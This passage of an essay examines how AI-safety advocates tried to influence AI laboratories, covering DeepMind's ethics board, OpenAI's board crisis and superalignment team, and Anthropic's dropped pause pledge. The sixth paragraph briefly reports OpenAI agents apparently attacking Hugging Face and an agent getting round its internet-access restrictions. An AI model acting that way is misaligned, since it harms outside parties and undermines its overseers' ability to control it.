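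Muehlhauser had predicted that AI laboratories would be unfriendly to some forms of differential technological development, and Wang's reaction to his recommendation fits the prediction. Wang courteously accepted that AGI safety was important and wished the Institute well with its research, but he rejected the request to slow down. A builder loses little by adding a safety feature or hiring a safety researcher, and may get a better product. If he slows down, he may lose the race, his investors and the chance to do what he has wanted to do for most of his life. Advocates who befriend builders will therefore probably succeed fairly often in getting safety additions but rarely in getting delay. This seriously limits what befriending builders can achieve, because the argument against helping them is about delay.

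### Influence inside the laboratories

Safety advocates have since tried cooperation on a much larger scale. DeepMind's founders, including Legg, made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. They then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. DeepMind did build a substantial safety team, so its founders seem to have had much more influence over what the company studied than over who controlled it.

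OpenAI was the clearest case of a donor buying influence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, granted it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board. Amodei, who already worked there, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. In November 2023 the board, which included Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The directors had complete formal control, but they couldn't use it against the wishes of employees and investors. Still, OpenAI published a good deal of safety research in the years after the grant, and it might have published less without the money.

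In July 2023 OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the following May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". As a departing manager he was not a neutral witness, but he was well placed to know how much computing power his team received.

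Anthropic is a stronger test, because people worried about AI founded it and have run it ever since. Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) connects the change with competition. Muehlhauser's prediction would lead one to expect this even of a company with safety-minded owners. The founders' concern may still have made a difference, since a company without it might never have made such a promise.

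However, laboratories have sometimes slowed down. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. These pauses show that a leading builder will stop for a while when its own systems alarm it, but not who or what persuaded it to stop, because safety staff, lawyers and fear of regulation would all have pushed for a pause.

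Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is better evidence that builders listen to one another. He called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed publicly that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Yudkowsky had been asking for much more for years without any such response. But Altman matched only the commitment on evaluators, which does not by itself slow development. Amodei also had his standing because Anthropic had built some of the world's most capable AI systems. Nobody knows how much sooner AGI will arrive because Anthropic exists, so nobody can judge whether that was a good trade.
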